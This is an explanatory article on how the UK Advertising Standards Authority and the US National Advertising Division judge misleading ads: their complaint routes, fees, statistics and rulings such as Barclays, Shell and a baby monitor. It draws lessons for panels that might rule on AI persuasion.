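# How advertising self-regulators judge misleading ads at scale, and what that shows for panels ruling on AI persuasion

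## The two bodies and the question they answer

In advertising self-regulation, an industry pays for a body outside government to judge its ads and mostly accepts the decisions. In the United Kingdom that body is the Advertising Standards Authority (ASA). In the United States it is the National Advertising Division (NAD), part of the non-profit BBB National Programs. When either body investigates a possibly misleading ad, its main question is whether the ad would probably mislead an ordinary consumer.

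The people who answer the question are often outside the ad's intended audience. A juror with a full head of hair may have to rule on a hair-loss shampoo, and nobody asks whether the ad worked on that juror. This makes the two bodies relevant to anyone who wants panels to rule on AI persuasion, meaning the influence of what an AI system says on what a person believes, wants or does. Such a panel would read someone else's conversation after it happened and decide whether the system had treated that person fairly. Advertising panels have made similar judgments as outsiders since the 1960s, and they have published their decisions. They also accept that ads are meant to persuade, so a complaint has to rest on more than an ad's attempt to do so.

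### How the industry came to judge itself

Legislation governed television advertisements in Britain from the start of commercial broadcasting in 1955, but there was no comparable regime for newspapers, posters and mailings. In 1961 advertisers, agencies and media owners formed the Committee of Advertising Practice (CAP), which wrote the first British Code of Advertising Practice. The following year the Molony Committee, an official inquiry into consumer protection, rejected the case for a British version of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency that polices unfair competition and deceptive trading. In its own history, the ASA credits the industry's move for that outcome. The account flatters the ASA, but the committee passage it quotes does support it. The committee preferred voluntary controls on condition that the scheme worked, and in particular on the "continued quality and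 independence of the Authority at its pinnacle".

That Authority was the ASA, which opened in 1962. James Best, CAP's current chair, describes it in ASA & CAP's *Annual Report 2025* as the industry's "judiciary and police force".

The advertising industry set up NAD in 1971, along with an appeal body, the National Advertising Review Board (NARB). BBB National Programs' *Frequently Asked Questions* traces NAD's founding to a decade of growing criticism from the consumer movement and to calls for government regulation of advertising. Both units belonged to the Council of Better Business Bureaus until 2019, when the council split in two. Despite its name, BBB National Programs is no longer affiliated with the Better Business Bureaus.

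Both bodies were set up under the threat of regulation, but NAD began in 1971 alongside an existing regulator, the FTC. The ASA took the place of a regulator that Britain had decided not to create, and for its first quarter-century it had no comparable legal backstop. In 1988, new regulations let it refer advertisers to the Office of Fair Trading if they persistently misled people and would not co-operate. Trading Standards, the UK's consumer-law enforcement service, took over that role in 2013. The ASA's remit also grew in 2004, when the communications regulator Ofcom contracted out responsibility for television and radio advertising to it, according to CAP's *History of self-regulation*.

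### What counts as an ad, and who writes the rules

In Britain, separate bodies write and apply the advertising rules. The Committee of Advertising Practice (CAP), whose members include trade bodies for advertisers, agencies and media, writes the code for non-broadcast advertising, and a sister committee writes the broadcast code. The Advertising Standards Authority (ASA) applies both codes, and its Council makes the final decision on what the rules mean. The Council is a jury of 12, with two-thirds of its members from outside advertising.

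CAP's Code covers print, posters, cinema, email and paid-for space online. It also covers what companies publish on their own websites and social media accounts, if the material is directly connected with supplying goods or services. CAP announced that extension in 2010, after a long run of complaints that the ASA could not take. By 2007 the ASA had to reject almost two in three complaints about online ads because they concerned claims on companies' own sites. Editorial content, political advertisements, private correspondence and live oral communications such as telephone sales calls remain outside the Code.

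NAD handles "national advertising", which *The Advertising Industry's Process of Voluntary Self-Regulation* (BBB National Programs, 2025) defines as any paid commercial message intended to bring about a sale or to persuade an audience of the value or usefulness of a company, product or service. The advertiser must control the message's content, and the message must reach the whole country or a substantial part of it, or be a test for a campaign that will. Product labels count as national advertising, whereas the CAP Code mostly excludes packaging. NAD does not handle political or issue advertising, or questions of taste and morality.

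That last exclusion is the biggest difference in scope. The CAP Code has whole chapters on harm and offence, children, gambling and alcohol, and the ASA puts a good deal of effort into them. NAD reviews ads only for truth and accuracy, which it treats as including ads that mislead by encouraging harmful stereotypes.

NAD has no real counterpart to the CAP Code either. BBB National Programs sets the procedure, and NAD's staff attorneys work from FTC law and earlier decisions. BBB National Programs sells access to an online archive of more than 6,000 cases going back to the 1970s, including those of NARB and a sister unit for children's advertising.

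### The law in the background

The British law is the *Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024*. Its chapter on unfair trading replaced regulations from 2008 and came into force in April 2025. The ASA does not enforce the Act, and the CAP Code does not have the force of law. But the ASA takes the Act's factors into account when it judges whether an ad misleads consumers, and CAP's *Appendix 1 The DMCCA and the BPRs* summarises them. An ad is misleading if it meets two conditions:

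1. It is likely to deceive consumers.
2. It is likely to cause them to take a "transactional decision" that they would not otherwise have taken.

Transactional decisions include whether to buy a product and on what terms, whether to keep or get rid of it, and whether to exercise a right under a contract. The Act also prohibits aggressive marketing (harassment, coercion or undue influence), and an ad can break this rule even if it contains no false statements.

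In the United States, Section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits unfair or deceptive acts or practices in commerce. The FTC defined "deceptive" in a 1983 policy statement and later restated the test (FTC, 2016). Something a company says, leaves out or does is deceptive if it is likely to mislead people who behave reasonably in the situation and is material, meaning that it would probably affect what they do or decide about a product. NAD's decisions are not findings that anyone broke this law, but they matter to advertisers partly because NAD refers advertisers to the FTC if they refuse to take part or comply.

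The two tests are similar. Under both, an ad is misleading only if it is likely to give a consumer of ordinary good sense a mistaken belief that could change a decision.

### The test applied to one ad

Suppose a company called Dorran puts up a bus-stop poster for a portable heater that reads "Warms your room in ten minutes. Winter will never be cosier." The photograph shows a family in T-shirts in a large open-plan living room, with snow piled against the windows. In Dorran's only test on file, the heater warmed a closed bedroom of ten square metres from 15°C to 20°C in nine minutes.

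"Warms your room in ten minutes" is an **express claim**, a message that the ad states in words. The poster also carries an **implied claim**, an unstated message that consumers would take from an ad. Here, it is that the heater will warm a room like the one in the photograph, in similar weather, in ten minutes. The CAP Code treats the two alike. Under the Code, a claim can be written, spoken or visual, and even a product's name can be one. The line about cosiness is puffery, an obvious exaggeration that the Code allows as long as it does not materially mislead.

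**Substantiation** is the evidence an advertiser must hold for an objective claim. Rule 3.7 of the Code requires documentary proof before the ad goes out, and the FTC expects advertisers to have a reasonable basis for express and implied claims before they publish them. Dorran's bedroom test supports a smaller claim than a passer-by would take from the poster. Even if Dorran tested the heater in a large room after the first complaint, it would still have broken the rule.

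The outcome now depends on whose reading of the poster counts. In Britain it is the **average consumer's**, and the Act describes this person as reasonably well informed, reasonably observant and reasonably circumspect. The average consumer knows that a portable heater will not warm a warehouse and does not take the line about cosiness literally, but would not think about the floor area of a test room while reading a poster at a bus stop. The Act also treats the average consumer as ignorant of anything the trader has concealed, even if it was possible to find it out elsewhere, so Dorran could not hide the size of its test room and then point to a review site that had mentioned it.

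The American counterpart is the **reasonable consumer**. NAD decides which messages an ad conveys based on how this consumer would understand it. An FTC guide for small businesses, in FindLaw's *Frequently Asked Questions*, describes the reasonable consumer as "the typical person looking at the ad".

The imagined reader can change with the audience. If Dorran mailed the same ad only to pensioners, the ASA would judge it from the average pensioner's point of view. It would also take the point of view of the average member of a particularly vulnerable group if Dorran could reasonably have foreseen that the ad would affect that group's economic behaviour.

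The last step is to ask whether the mistake matters, and here it clearly could. Someone with a large, cold living room might well buy the heater because of the photograph when they otherwise wouldn't have. The poster is probably misleading, although a panel could reasonably split over the photograph, since some members might see only a stock image of a happy family.

The words "likely to mislead" in the American test mean that the government need not prove that an ad actually misled any consumer, as F&I and Showroom, a trade magazine for car dealers, explains. The ASA rules on the likely effect on consumers and disregards the marketer's intentions, so Dorran's motives are irrelevant. Both features would suit a panel on AI persuasion, which would struggle to establish what a system intended and would often be unable to tell whether the conversation changed the user's mind.

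### Who brings the cases, and how many there are

Complaining to the ASA is free, and its complaints come "overwhelmingly from the public". Some complainants feel cheated, while others have just seen an ad that looked wrong to them and can complain without laboratory evidence.

NAD also accepts challenges from anyone, including consumers. Companies pay a filing fee based on their size, with waivers for those that can show hardship, and a serious challenge usually includes legal argument and often test data. The fee and the preparation affect who files. According to BBB National Programs' *National Advertising Division Annual Report 2025* (2026), competitors brought 106 of the cases that NAD closed that year. NAD opened 34 from its own monitoring of the market, public interest groups brought three, and consumers brought none. AT&T, Verizon and T-Mobile repeatedly challenged one another's phone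 and network advertising, and Procter & Gamble filed cases over rival companies' nappies and mouthwash.

A challenger of this kind knows the market and has not been misled by the ad. It objects because it expects the ad to mislead other people and reduce its own sales. In a typical NAD case, then, the ad has misled neither the complainant nor the attorney deciding the case, and the process still works. Its weakness is that a misleading claim that hurts no particular competitor may never reach NAD through a challenge, which is one reason for the monitoring programme. When NAD staff choose what to pursue, they consider, among other things, whether an ad targets vulnerable people and whether it makes claims that consumers cannot check for themselves.

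The ASA resolved over 40,000 complaints in 2025, but its Council formally rules on only a few hundred cases in a typical year. The complaints concerned 25,397 ads, because many people may object to the same ad, and the ASA groups their complaints into one case. NAD closed 143 cases in 2025, and 24 of those were checks on whether an advertiser had complied with an earlier decision. That left 119 new disputes for the whole United States, or just over two a week.

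## Who may complain and which complaints are investigated

The ASA could deal with complaints about 25,397 ads in 2025 because its staff closed most cases without investigating them. NAD gets far fewer cases, largely because a company normally has to pay thousands of dollars to bring one.

### Making a complaint to the ASA

The ASA's *Non-broadcast Complaint Handling Procedures* cover complaints about posters, print and most online ads. A separate version covers television and radio. Both took effect on 29 May 2026, after a review meant partly to simplify the language.

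Almost anyone can complain to the ASA for free. The exceptions are mostly insiders, such as Council members and ASA employees. The ASA can also stop accepting complaints from someone who keeps sending trivial or vexatious ones. Complainants have to supply the ad, with a link and a screenshot if they saw it online. Online ads often change or disappear, so the ASA may be unable to act without them.

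A complaint must usually arrive within three months of the ad's last appearance, and it should make no more than three points. If someone makes more and the case goes to a formal investigation, ASA staff pick the three they consider most important, and the rest get no ruling even if they are good objections. Staff can also add points of their own. The ASA's *Limiting the number of points of complaint* explains that a few complaints with many points were taking up a disproportionate amount of the regulator's time.

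A competitor must normally write to the advertiser before complaining to the ASA. If a rival of Dorran, the heater company in the earlier example, objects to the bus-stop poster, its letter has to set out the claim it disputes and the facts behind its objection. A senior employee should normally sign or authorise the letter. Dorran then has five working days to give a substantive response. If it doesn't, or if the two companies can't agree, the rival can take the correspondence to the ASA. The rival can't stay anonymous, although a member of the public normally can. In rare cases the ASA will waive the letter, for instance if the complaint suggests a serious breach. The ASA's figures don't include disputes that the companies settle at this stage.

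### The routes a case can take

Staff first check whether the ad falls within the Code's scope, then whether it appears to break the rules. The case then takes one of six routes, each with a target time counted from the day the complaint arrives.

| Route | What the ASA does | Target (working days) |
|---|---|---|
| Outside remit | Closes the case and points the complainant to another body if it can | 10 |
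| No additional investigation | Closes the case because the ad does not appear to break the Code, or because further action would be disproportionate | 15 |
| No additional investigation after Council decision | Asks the Council to confirm that there is no case to answer | 20 |
| Advice Notice | Explains the possible breach to the advertiser and gives advice, without asking for a promise to comply | 25 |
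| Informal investigation | Closes the case once the advertiser promises to change or withdraw the ad | 35 |
| Formal investigation | Puts the case to the Council for a published ruling | 60 for standard harm and offence cases; 115 for complex ones and for all other cases, including misleading ads |

A formal ruling on a misleading ad can therefore take more than five months and still be on time. In 2025 the ASA met its time targets in 87% to 89% of non-broadcast cases, depending on the type of case. Its goal was 80%.

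If an ad does appear to break the Code, staff ask four questions before deciding what to do about it:

1. What harm has the ad caused, or might it cause?
2. What are the risks of acting, compared with not acting?
3. What effect would the ASA's intervention probably have?
4. How much effort would be proportionate to the problem?

Staff already think the ad might mislead people, and they use these four considerations only to decide how much of the ASA's time it deserves. They can return to them at any point in the case. According to the ASA's *Prioritisation principles*, the same considerations apply to problems it learns about from research or other regulators. The ASA publishes no weights or thresholds for them, so two careful members of staff could choose different routes for the same complaint.

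The ASA started sorting complaints this way in November 2015. It said in *Tackling the issues that matter most* that it would spend less time on ads that were unlikely to have had a significant impact on consumers. Its chief executive, Guy Parker, had already accepted in Marketing Week's *What the ASA's new strategy means for marketers* that many complainants would get a lower level of service.

The ASA may not act on every breach. When it explained the three-point cap, it promised "always to act" where a complaint indicated that an advertiser had broken the rules. Under the current procedures, however, staff can close a case if further action would be disproportionate.

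The ASA would probably investigate Dorran's poster informally. The company could easily replace the photograph, it has no record of ignoring the Code, and a handful of complaints about a heater would not usually justify a formal case. ASA staff would write to Dorran, get its promise to change the poster and close the file. The ASA would then list Dorran publicly among advertisers that had agreed to make changes, but would not rule on what the photograph implied. If Dorran refused, or if the ASA wanted to settle a policy on room sizes in heater ads, the case could go to the Council.

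### What happened to the cases in 2025

The figures below come from the ASA's *2025 Complaints and Cases by Media*. The percentages are calculated from its case counts.

| Outcome | Cases | Share of all cases | Complaints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not investigated | 22,220 | 87.5% | 36,378 |
| Informal investigation | 2,794 | 11.0% | 3,141 |
| Formal investigation | 383 | 1.5% | 600 |
| – upheld wholly or in part | 279 | 1.1% | 404 |
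| – not upheld | 30 | 0.1% | 115 |
| – withdrawn | 74 | 0.3% | 81 |
| **Total** | **25,397** | **100%** | **40,119** |

The 22,220 ads that the ASA did not investigate were not all cleared. Many presumably complied with the Code, but others were outside the ASA's remit or contained possible breaches that staff thought too minor to pursue. Some were obvious breaches, because staff can pass a clear-cut case straight to the ASA's compliance team without an investigation. The ASA does not publish a breakdown, so an outsider can't tell how many ads were of each kind.

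The ASA counts 2,728 of the 2,794 informal cases as "upheld / action taken", although the Council ruled on none of them. The table has no separate line for Advice Notices. They are probably among the informal cases, since the ASA's performance chart puts the 25-day and 35-day targets under that heading. If so, some of the advertisers in this group received advice and promised nothing.

The ASA's investigation rate also differed by medium, at about 15% for non-broadcast cases and under 2% for broadcast ones. This is probably partly because two industry bodies, Clearcast and Radiocentre, approve television and radio ads before they air. Broadcast complaints are also much more likely to be about offence, and viewers can dislike an ad that breaks no rule.

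The ASA could not afford to treat every complaint as a formal case. Its *Performance against our 2025 objectives* puts the average cost of a "no additional investigation" case at £62, an informal investigation at £325 and a formal one at £1,227. Formal investigations of all 25,397 cases would therefore have cost about £31 million. The mix of routes the ASA actually used cost roughly £2.8 million, if £62 is a fair average for the cases it did not investigate. About half of that went on cases that staff closed at the first stage.

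### Why 90% of decided complaints succeed

The Council decided 309 formal cases in 2025 and upheld the complaint, at least in part, in 279 of them (90%). ASA staff had already removed the weak cases and settled most of the easy ones, so this rate does not show that most British ads are misleading or that the Council nearly always sides with the complainant.

If 1,000 ads drew complaints and the cases were resolved in the ASA's proportions, staff would close 875 and settle 110. Of the remaining 15, the Council would uphold 11 and reject one, and three would be withdrawn. If staff were excellent and none of the 875 ads broke the rules, about 12% of the original 1,000 would be in breach. If staff were careless and 200 of the 875 were misleading, the true share would be about 32%, but the uphold rate would be the same. The uphold rate therefore can't show how well staff sort complaints, because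 the Council never sees the cases they close.

The 1,000 ads aren't typical of advertising either, since somebody objected to each of them. When the ASA has checked ads itself, the results have varied widely by sector. According to the *ASA & CAP Annual Report 2025*, 96% of nearly 6,000 online alcohol ads appeared to comply with the rules, while only about 57% of the influencer ads in another sample followed the rules on labelling. Those samples are a much better guide than complaints to how many ads break the rules, at least in the sectors they cover.

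The uphold rate is just as poor a measure of bias. A Council that favoured complainants would uphold most complaints, but so would a fair Council that received mostly strong cases. If staff were too lenient with big advertisers and closed their cases early, the Council would never see those cases, and its uphold rate could stay at 90%. Detecting bias would require comparing how staff and the Council handled similar complaints about different advertisers from the day they arrived.

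The uphold rate also depends on whether cases or individual complaints are counted. The 30 cases that failed at the Council drew 115 complaints, or nearly four each, while the 279 that succeeded averaged fewer than one and a half. Counting each complaint separately would lower the uphold rate from 90% to 78%. Ads that drew many complaints lost less often, possibly because a large number of complaints can bring a borderline ad before the Council when a single complaint would not.

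### How NAD limits its cases

NAD does much of its filtering through its filing rules. The challenger has to identify itself, so a law firm can't file on behalf of a secret client. It also has to list every express and implied claim it wants NAD to consider. NAD can then refuse the case, or close it later, on any of these grounds:

- The advertising is not national.
- The claims are the subject of pending litigation, a court order, or a federal agency's order or consent decree.
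- The advertiser permanently withdrew the claims before the complaint and promises in writing not to use them again.
- The issues are so technical that NAD could not analyse them meaningfully.
- The complaint lacks merit, or does not fit the purpose of self-regulation well enough to justify the resources.

The last ground gives NAD discretion much like the ASA's proportionality test. NAD can also ask a challenger to drop some of its claims, and it may refuse to handle a case if either side publicises it.

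A challenger chooses among three tracks, mainly according to how complicated the evidence is. BBB National Programs publishes the conditions and the fees, which have applied since January 2026. Members of its National Partner programme pay 20% less than the fees shown here.

| | Fast-Track SWIFT | Standard | Complex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suitable for | One well-defined issue without complex evidence | Several claims about one product or product line | Complex evidence, or many claims about various products |
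| Opening letter | 5 pages | 20 pages | 30 pages |
| Exhibits | 5 | No limit | No limit |
| Fee if annual revenue is under $250 million | $15,750 | $10,500 | $31,500 |
| Fee if revenue is between $250 million and $5 billion | $44,100 | $38,850 | $55,650 |
| Fee if revenue is over $5 billion | $55,650 | $50,400 | $82,950 |
| Usual time to a decision | 20 business days from the start | 20 business days after the final meeting | 30 business days after the final meeting |

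SWIFT stands for Single Well-defined Issue Fast Track. A cheaper version, at a flat $14,700, covers disputes that are only about whether a disclosure is adequate. A subsidiary pays according to its parent's revenue, so a large group cannot file cheaply through a small company.

The percentage surcharge for Fast-Track is highest for small companies. A business with revenue under $250 million pays 50% more than it would for the Standard track, while one with revenue over $5 billion pays about 10% more. Hardship waivers can reduce the cost.

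NAD checks within two business days whether a case belongs on the Fast-Track, and the advertiser then has four business days to object. In BakerHostetler's *NAD Trips and Tricks 2026* (2026), a podcast from an American law firm, the lawyer Amy Mudge describes a Fast-Track case about an ad that said beer shouldn't taste like water. Her side challenged the line, arguing that it implied something about a competitor's beer. The advertiser called it a joke. There was no taste test for NAD to examine, so the case involved no complex evidence and stayed on the Fast-Track. NAD found that the ad did make a claim and recommended that the advertiser stop using it.

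Mudge says companies also use Fast-Track for test cases. A challenger can win quickly on one claim, then use the decision as leverage over similar claims without paying for a full case that might take six months. Few challengers want to pay more for a slower decision on the Complex track.

Fast-Track filings had nearly tripled over three years by 2024, according to Kilpatrick's *NAD 2024 Annual Report*, a law firm's summary of that year's figures. That growth may now be slowing. Of the 143 cases NAD closed in 2025, 26 were Fast-Track (18%), 54 were Standard cases from outside challengers (38%), 33 were Standard cases from NAD's own monitoring (23%), 24 were compliance checks (17%) and six were Complex (4%). The mix hardly changed in roughly the first half of 2026, when BakerHostetler's rounded, preliminary figures put about 40% of cases on the Standard track and about 20% each in monitoring,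 compliance and Fast-Track.

The selection effect is at least as strong at NAD as at the ASA. In the 2025 figures from BBB National Programs, the advertiser had adequate support for its claims in six cases, had to modify or discontinue them in 58, and received a mixture of the two outcomes in 28. The challenge succeeded at least partly in 93% of these 92 cases. A company that has to pay a five-figure fee and risk annoying a competitor has good reason to file only when it expects to win something.

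### What free complaints and filing fees each miss

Because complaining is free, the ASA hears about ads from every part of the market, including those from small advertisers that no competitor would bother to challenge. It also learns what annoys people, which is useful even if most complaints go no further. Its staff keep a record of closed complaints and look for patterns in it.

But people can only complain about what they notice. A shopper can spot an undisclosed delivery charge much more easily than a badly designed clinical trial. Parker accepted this in Mondaq's *New focus for the ASA*, where he said that complaints "don't perfectly correlate with the problems that are out there". He also told Marketing Week that the ASA was probably neglecting some issues because they never appeared in its "complaints bag".

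The number of complaints also depends on how many people see an ad. In 2025 the ASA received 15,137 complaints about television ads in 3,840 cases, or almost four per case. Online ads produced 20,728 complaints in 18,077 cases, or just over one per case. Millions of people may see a television ad, while an online ad might reach a narrow group who don't know that anyone else has seen it. A conversation with an AI system is a more extreme case, because usually only the user sees it.

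Filing fees lead to fewer, better-prepared cases. The challenger can often identify flaws in the advertiser's tests, and does work that the ASA's staff would otherwise have to do. This helps NAD write detailed decisions on difficult evidence.

Because NAD relies on competitors to bring complaints, the cases it hears are not closely connected to the harm that ads do. A competitor will pay to stop a claim that takes its customers, whether or not the claim does much damage to the public. It has little reason to challenge an exaggeration that every company in the industry uses. NAD's own monitoring fills only part of this gap.

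Abolishing the fee would not by itself bring consumers in. NAD's procedures set fees for "competitive challenges", yet consumers brought none of the 2025 cases. Most people have probably never heard of NAD, and a list of express and implied claims is a lot to expect from a consumer. The ASA asks for a copy of the ad and a short explanation, and this simplicity probably matters as much as the price.

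### Errors among the closed cases

Free access creates a different risk, because the ASA has to close so many cases quickly that even a very low error rate would matter. If staff wrongly closed 1% of the 22,220 cases they did not investigate in 2025, they missed 222 ads that deserved action. The Council upheld 279 complaints all year. At a 2% error rate, staff would have missed 444 ads.

Nobody outside the ASA can say what the real rate is. The Independent Reviewer considers requests to reopen Council decisions but cannot review cases that staff closed on their own. When staff close a case as needing no additional investigation, the complainant usually gets an automatic reference number and hears nothing more. Complainants who disagree with the closure can complain to the ASA itself through its service complaints procedure, but few will do so if they don't know why their complaint failed.

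The ASA's *Our performance* reports that the Ombudsman Association, a membership body for complaint handlers, has validated the ASA's systems and processes. This offers some reassurance, but a sound process can still produce wrong decisions, and checking the process is not the same as rereading the files. The ASA's satisfaction figures are also a poor measure of accuracy, since people tend to be happier when they win. In 2025, 77% of complainants in formal cases were satisfied, compared with 56% of those whose cases the Council closed without further investigation. The published figures leave out the largest group, people whose complaints staff closed on their own.

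The ASA would learn much more from a random audit. If independent reviewers reread 300 closed cases and found no mistakes, the ASA could be about 95% confident that its error rate was below 1%. The reviewers would need to check decisions about remit as well as content. Solicitors Journal's *Regulator in the firing line* describes a campaign group whose earlier complaints the ASA had dismissed because of where the ads appeared. The group then accused the ASA of misleading the public in its own advertising about how much it regulates. An audit could show whether staff had applied the limits of the remit correctly, but not whether those limits were sensible.

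NAD has a better check on the cases it turns away, because a challenger can appeal to the chair of NARB, its appeal body, on the ground that NAD's decision about its jurisdiction was clearly wrong. But most of what NAD misses never becomes a case. An auditor could find the complaints that ASA staff closed by mistake, because the ASA has a file for each one, but there is no file when a company decides that a challenge to NAD isn't worth $10,500.

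## Working out what an ad tells the average consumer

When the ASA or NAD investigates an ad, it first works out what people would take the ad to mean. That often settles the case, because a company may have good evidence for one reading of its ad and none for another. Dorran can prove its heater claim if passers-by think of a small bedroom, but not if they picture the living room in the photograph.

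The two bodies ask much the same questions, in roughly this order:

1. Who is the ad for, and who will see it?
2. What would those people take from the whole ad, including its pictures and setting?
3. Which claims does it therefore make, in words or by implication?
4. Does it leave out something people need to know?
5. If there is small print, does it correct the false impression?
6. Would the message affect a decision about the product?

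Rulings don't always spell out every step, and one step often decides the outcome.

### Whose reading counts

The ASA usually imagines how an average member of an ad's audience would understand the ad, as CAP explains in its appendix to the Code. The audience may be the general public or a narrower group, such as pensioners.

The ASA also considers an ad's effect on vulnerable groups if the advertiser could have foreseen it. The appendix lists health, age, credulity and circumstances as possible reasons for vulnerability. For example, an ad promising to clear all your debts by Friday could fool someone facing bailiffs, even though it might not fool the average adult, and a debt company could foresee that such people would read it. In these cases, the *Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024* replaces the ordinary average consumer with the average member of the vulnerable group.

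Vulnerability can also come from what people believe. *The DMCC Act and consumer protection* (Driscoll and Roake, 2025) reports an example from the Competition and Markets Authority, a UK consumer-law enforcer: people who worry a lot about the environment may be more susceptible to misleading green claims. Taken far enough, this idea would make almost any keen audience vulnerable, since advertisers usually want to reach people who care about a subject.

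The choice of audience decided the ASA's 2025 ruling on Barclays. The ad, in *The Economist*, was headlined "POWERING a more sustainable future". It showed members of the investment bank team, including the heads of its sustainable banking and energy transition groups, and offered clients advice and finance for the move to a low-carbon future. The complainant objected that the ad left out Barclays' contribution to greenhouse gas emissions.

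The ad was for Barclays' investment bank and addressed senior people at companies that could buy its services. The ASA accepted that ordinary consumers, who couldn't buy them, also read *The Economist* and would recognise Barclays as a high-street bank. But it decided that the ad's intended readers would see an offer to help clients meet their own goals and were unlikely to take it as a description of everything Barclays finances, so the ad could leave out the bank's overall emissions. If the ad had been a poster outside a high-street branch, people might well have taken the same headline as a claim about the whole bank, and leaving out the emissions would have mattered much more.

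An advertiser can't narrow its audience through targeting settings alone. Shell Energy used tags and interest-based targeting to direct a LinkedIn ad at particular readers, but the ASA found that the targeting was still fairly wide and general consumers had seen the ad. The ASA still rejected the complaint. In the Barclays case, the ASA relied on the ad's content as well as its placement, since the ad named the investment bank and described a service for businesses.

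### The message of the whole ad

The central rule in the Code's section on misleading ads is that "Marketing communications must not materially mislead or be likely to do so." When applying it, the ASA considers the impression an ad creates as well as its specific claims. Advertisers can't avoid the rule by presenting a factual claim as an opinion.

A case about a baby monitor shows why it helps to separate an ad's claims before looking at the evidence. Horizon Brands sold the Tiny Traveler Ai Classic, which has a camera with an AI chip and a separate screen for parents. In December 2025, BBB National Programs (2025) announced the result of a joint inquiry by NAD and the Children's Advertising Review Unit (CARU), NAD's sister unit for children's advertising and privacy.

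NAD had little difficulty with the phrase "AI-Powered" because the company had evidence about the chip. Kelley Drye's *NAD Examines AI Claims* explains that NAD also considered the implied claim that the AI enabled the monitor to detect laughing and crying. In internal tests, the monitor was about 89% accurate for laughter and 78% for crying. NAD thought the testing was too limited to support the detection claims as advertised. It recommended that the company clearly disclose that the feature worked only if the baby was in the frame and at a certain distance from the camera.

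In the company's tests, the "Virtual Fence" movement alerts were about 90% accurate. NAD decided that the advertising could be understood as assuring parents that their baby would be safe, when the monitor only gave them information to act on. The company had not substantiated that assurance, so NAD recommended dropping the language about ensuring an infant's safety and letting parents "rest easy". The test result might support a modest claim about the alerts, but it falls far short of supporting a promise that a baby will be safe.

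Horizon agreed during the inquiry to drop another line, "Always Safe, Always Close", so NAD did not rule on what it meant. CARU found no breach of its privacy guidelines because the monitor stored its images on a removable card and uploaded nothing.

A claim can also be read broadly when nothing in its context limits it. The baby-monitor company Nanit called its product the "#1 baby monitor" without specifying which products it outsold. NAD found nothing in the context that limited the claim to video monitors, so the sales comparison had to include products such as Owlet's Dream Sock, according to BBB National Programs' *National Advertising Division Recommends Nanit Discontinue “#1 Baby Monitor” Claims*. Similarly, readers who see a low price will assume they have a fair chance of getting it. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) takes an ASA ruling against the holiday company Haven as a warning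 that a significant proportion of products must be available at the advertised low price.

### Omissions and small print

An ad can mislead by leaving something out, even if everything it says is true. Rule 3.3 of the Code forbids advertisers to omit "material information", meaning what the average consumer needs to make an informed decision about the product. Putting the information where people are unlikely to see or hear it counts as omitting it. But the ASA makes allowances for ads with little time or space, and looks at whether the advertiser provided the information elsewhere.

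An ad about real green projects can still mislead if it leaves out context. In April 2025, the ASA upheld a complaint about a social media ad for TotalEnergies. According to *Total Energies advert banned for greenwash*, by the campaign group Badvertising, the ad focused on wind power and did not mention that the company's operations were still mostly in fossil fuels. The ASA's *Environmental claims* explains that a company in a high-carbon industry is likely to break the rules if it advertises only its greener work, with no context about its overall environmental impact.

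The other ruling was on a television ad for Shell. Marketing Beat's *ASA clears Shell campaign branded ‘misleading’, but bans Total ad* (2025) reported both. In the Shell ad, a person in overalls walks past electric-vehicle chargers, an offshore gas rig, a kitchen where a meal is cooking on gas, and a laboratory with miniature wind farms. On-screen text listed Shell's global investments in 2023 as 68% oil and gas, 23% low-carbon energy and 9% non-energy products. The ASA rejected 75 complaints that the ad gave a misleading impression of Shell's environmental impact.

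The ASA thought viewers would know that Shell was in a high-carbon industry, but not necessarily how much of its business was lower-carbon. An ad about the chargers alone would have taken advantage of what they didn't know. But the central section of this ad was about gas, so the ASA thought viewers would understand that Shell did both, and the text gave the balance between the two.

Some complainants disputed the figures. Shell had reported that 13% of its capital spending aligned with an EU system for classifying sustainable activities, well below the 23% in the ad. The ASA replied that UK companies did not have to use the EU system in their advertising, and that Shell had taken its figures from an annual report that followed international accounting standards.

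The two rulings are consistent in method, although the campaigners Badvertising and Adfree Cities called them contradictory. Both times, the ASA asked whether the ad gave enough context for its green claims, and only Shell's ad showed fossil fuels and gave the proportions. The Shell ruling is weaker where it relies on on-screen text. *Broadband Fibre Qualitative Research* (2017), commissioned by the ASA, found that television ads for broadband took people longest to understand and were the easiest to misread, because the music, pictures and story dominated. A viewer of Shell's ad could easily have remembered the engineer and missed the percentages. But the ad also showed gas in its pictures, so the ruling did not depend entirely on the text.

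The ASA judged the Shell and Barclays ads under the wording in force before 7 April 2025, when the codes changed to match the new Act. The older rule banned ads from misleading consumers by omitting material information, whereas the current one bans the omission itself. The same reasoning would probably apply now, since under both rules the ASA has to decide what consumers need to know.

Under the Code, qualifications such as small print must be clear, and they "may clarify but must not mislead by contradicting the claims that they qualify". British Gas advertised a saving that depended on several assumptions, including medium energy use, a D-rated boiler as the comparison, and a customer who gave up gas completely. The ASA ruled that these details belonged in the ad itself, not only on the page it linked to, according to Gordons' *ASA ruling on greener heating and insulation products*.

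Dorran could add "tested in a 10 m² bedroom" to the bottom of its poster. This would be a useful detail if the poster showed a bedroom, but it would contradict the photograph of a large open-plan living room, and many people at the bus stop would see only the photograph.

### Whether the message would change a decision

According to the ASA's *Misleading advertising*, a false impression usually makes an ad misleading only if it is also likely to change a consumer's transactional decision. That decision can be much smaller than a purchase, such as enquiring further about a package, an example the ASA gave in its broadband research.

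Some rules don't require this test because the law treats the practices they ban as unfair in all circumstances. The Code marks these rules with an asterisk. One of them bans rushing people into a choice by falsely claiming that an offer is about to end, so the ASA doesn't have to consider whether the false deadline would have changed anyone's mind.

The test is close to a formality for most ads, because companies rarely pay to advertise things that nobody cares about. It is harder to apply when people misunderstand a word but don't seem to mind.

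### Reading an ad with or without a survey

The ASA and NAD interpret most ads without asking consumers. The ASA cites no survey in its rulings on Shell or Barclays. It states what viewers or readers would understand and points to the parts of the ad that support this. ASA staff may ask the Council for a preliminary view of how people are likely to interpret an ad. NAD's attorneys rely on their own reading, and BBB National Programs mentions no consumer survey in its account of the baby monitor case.

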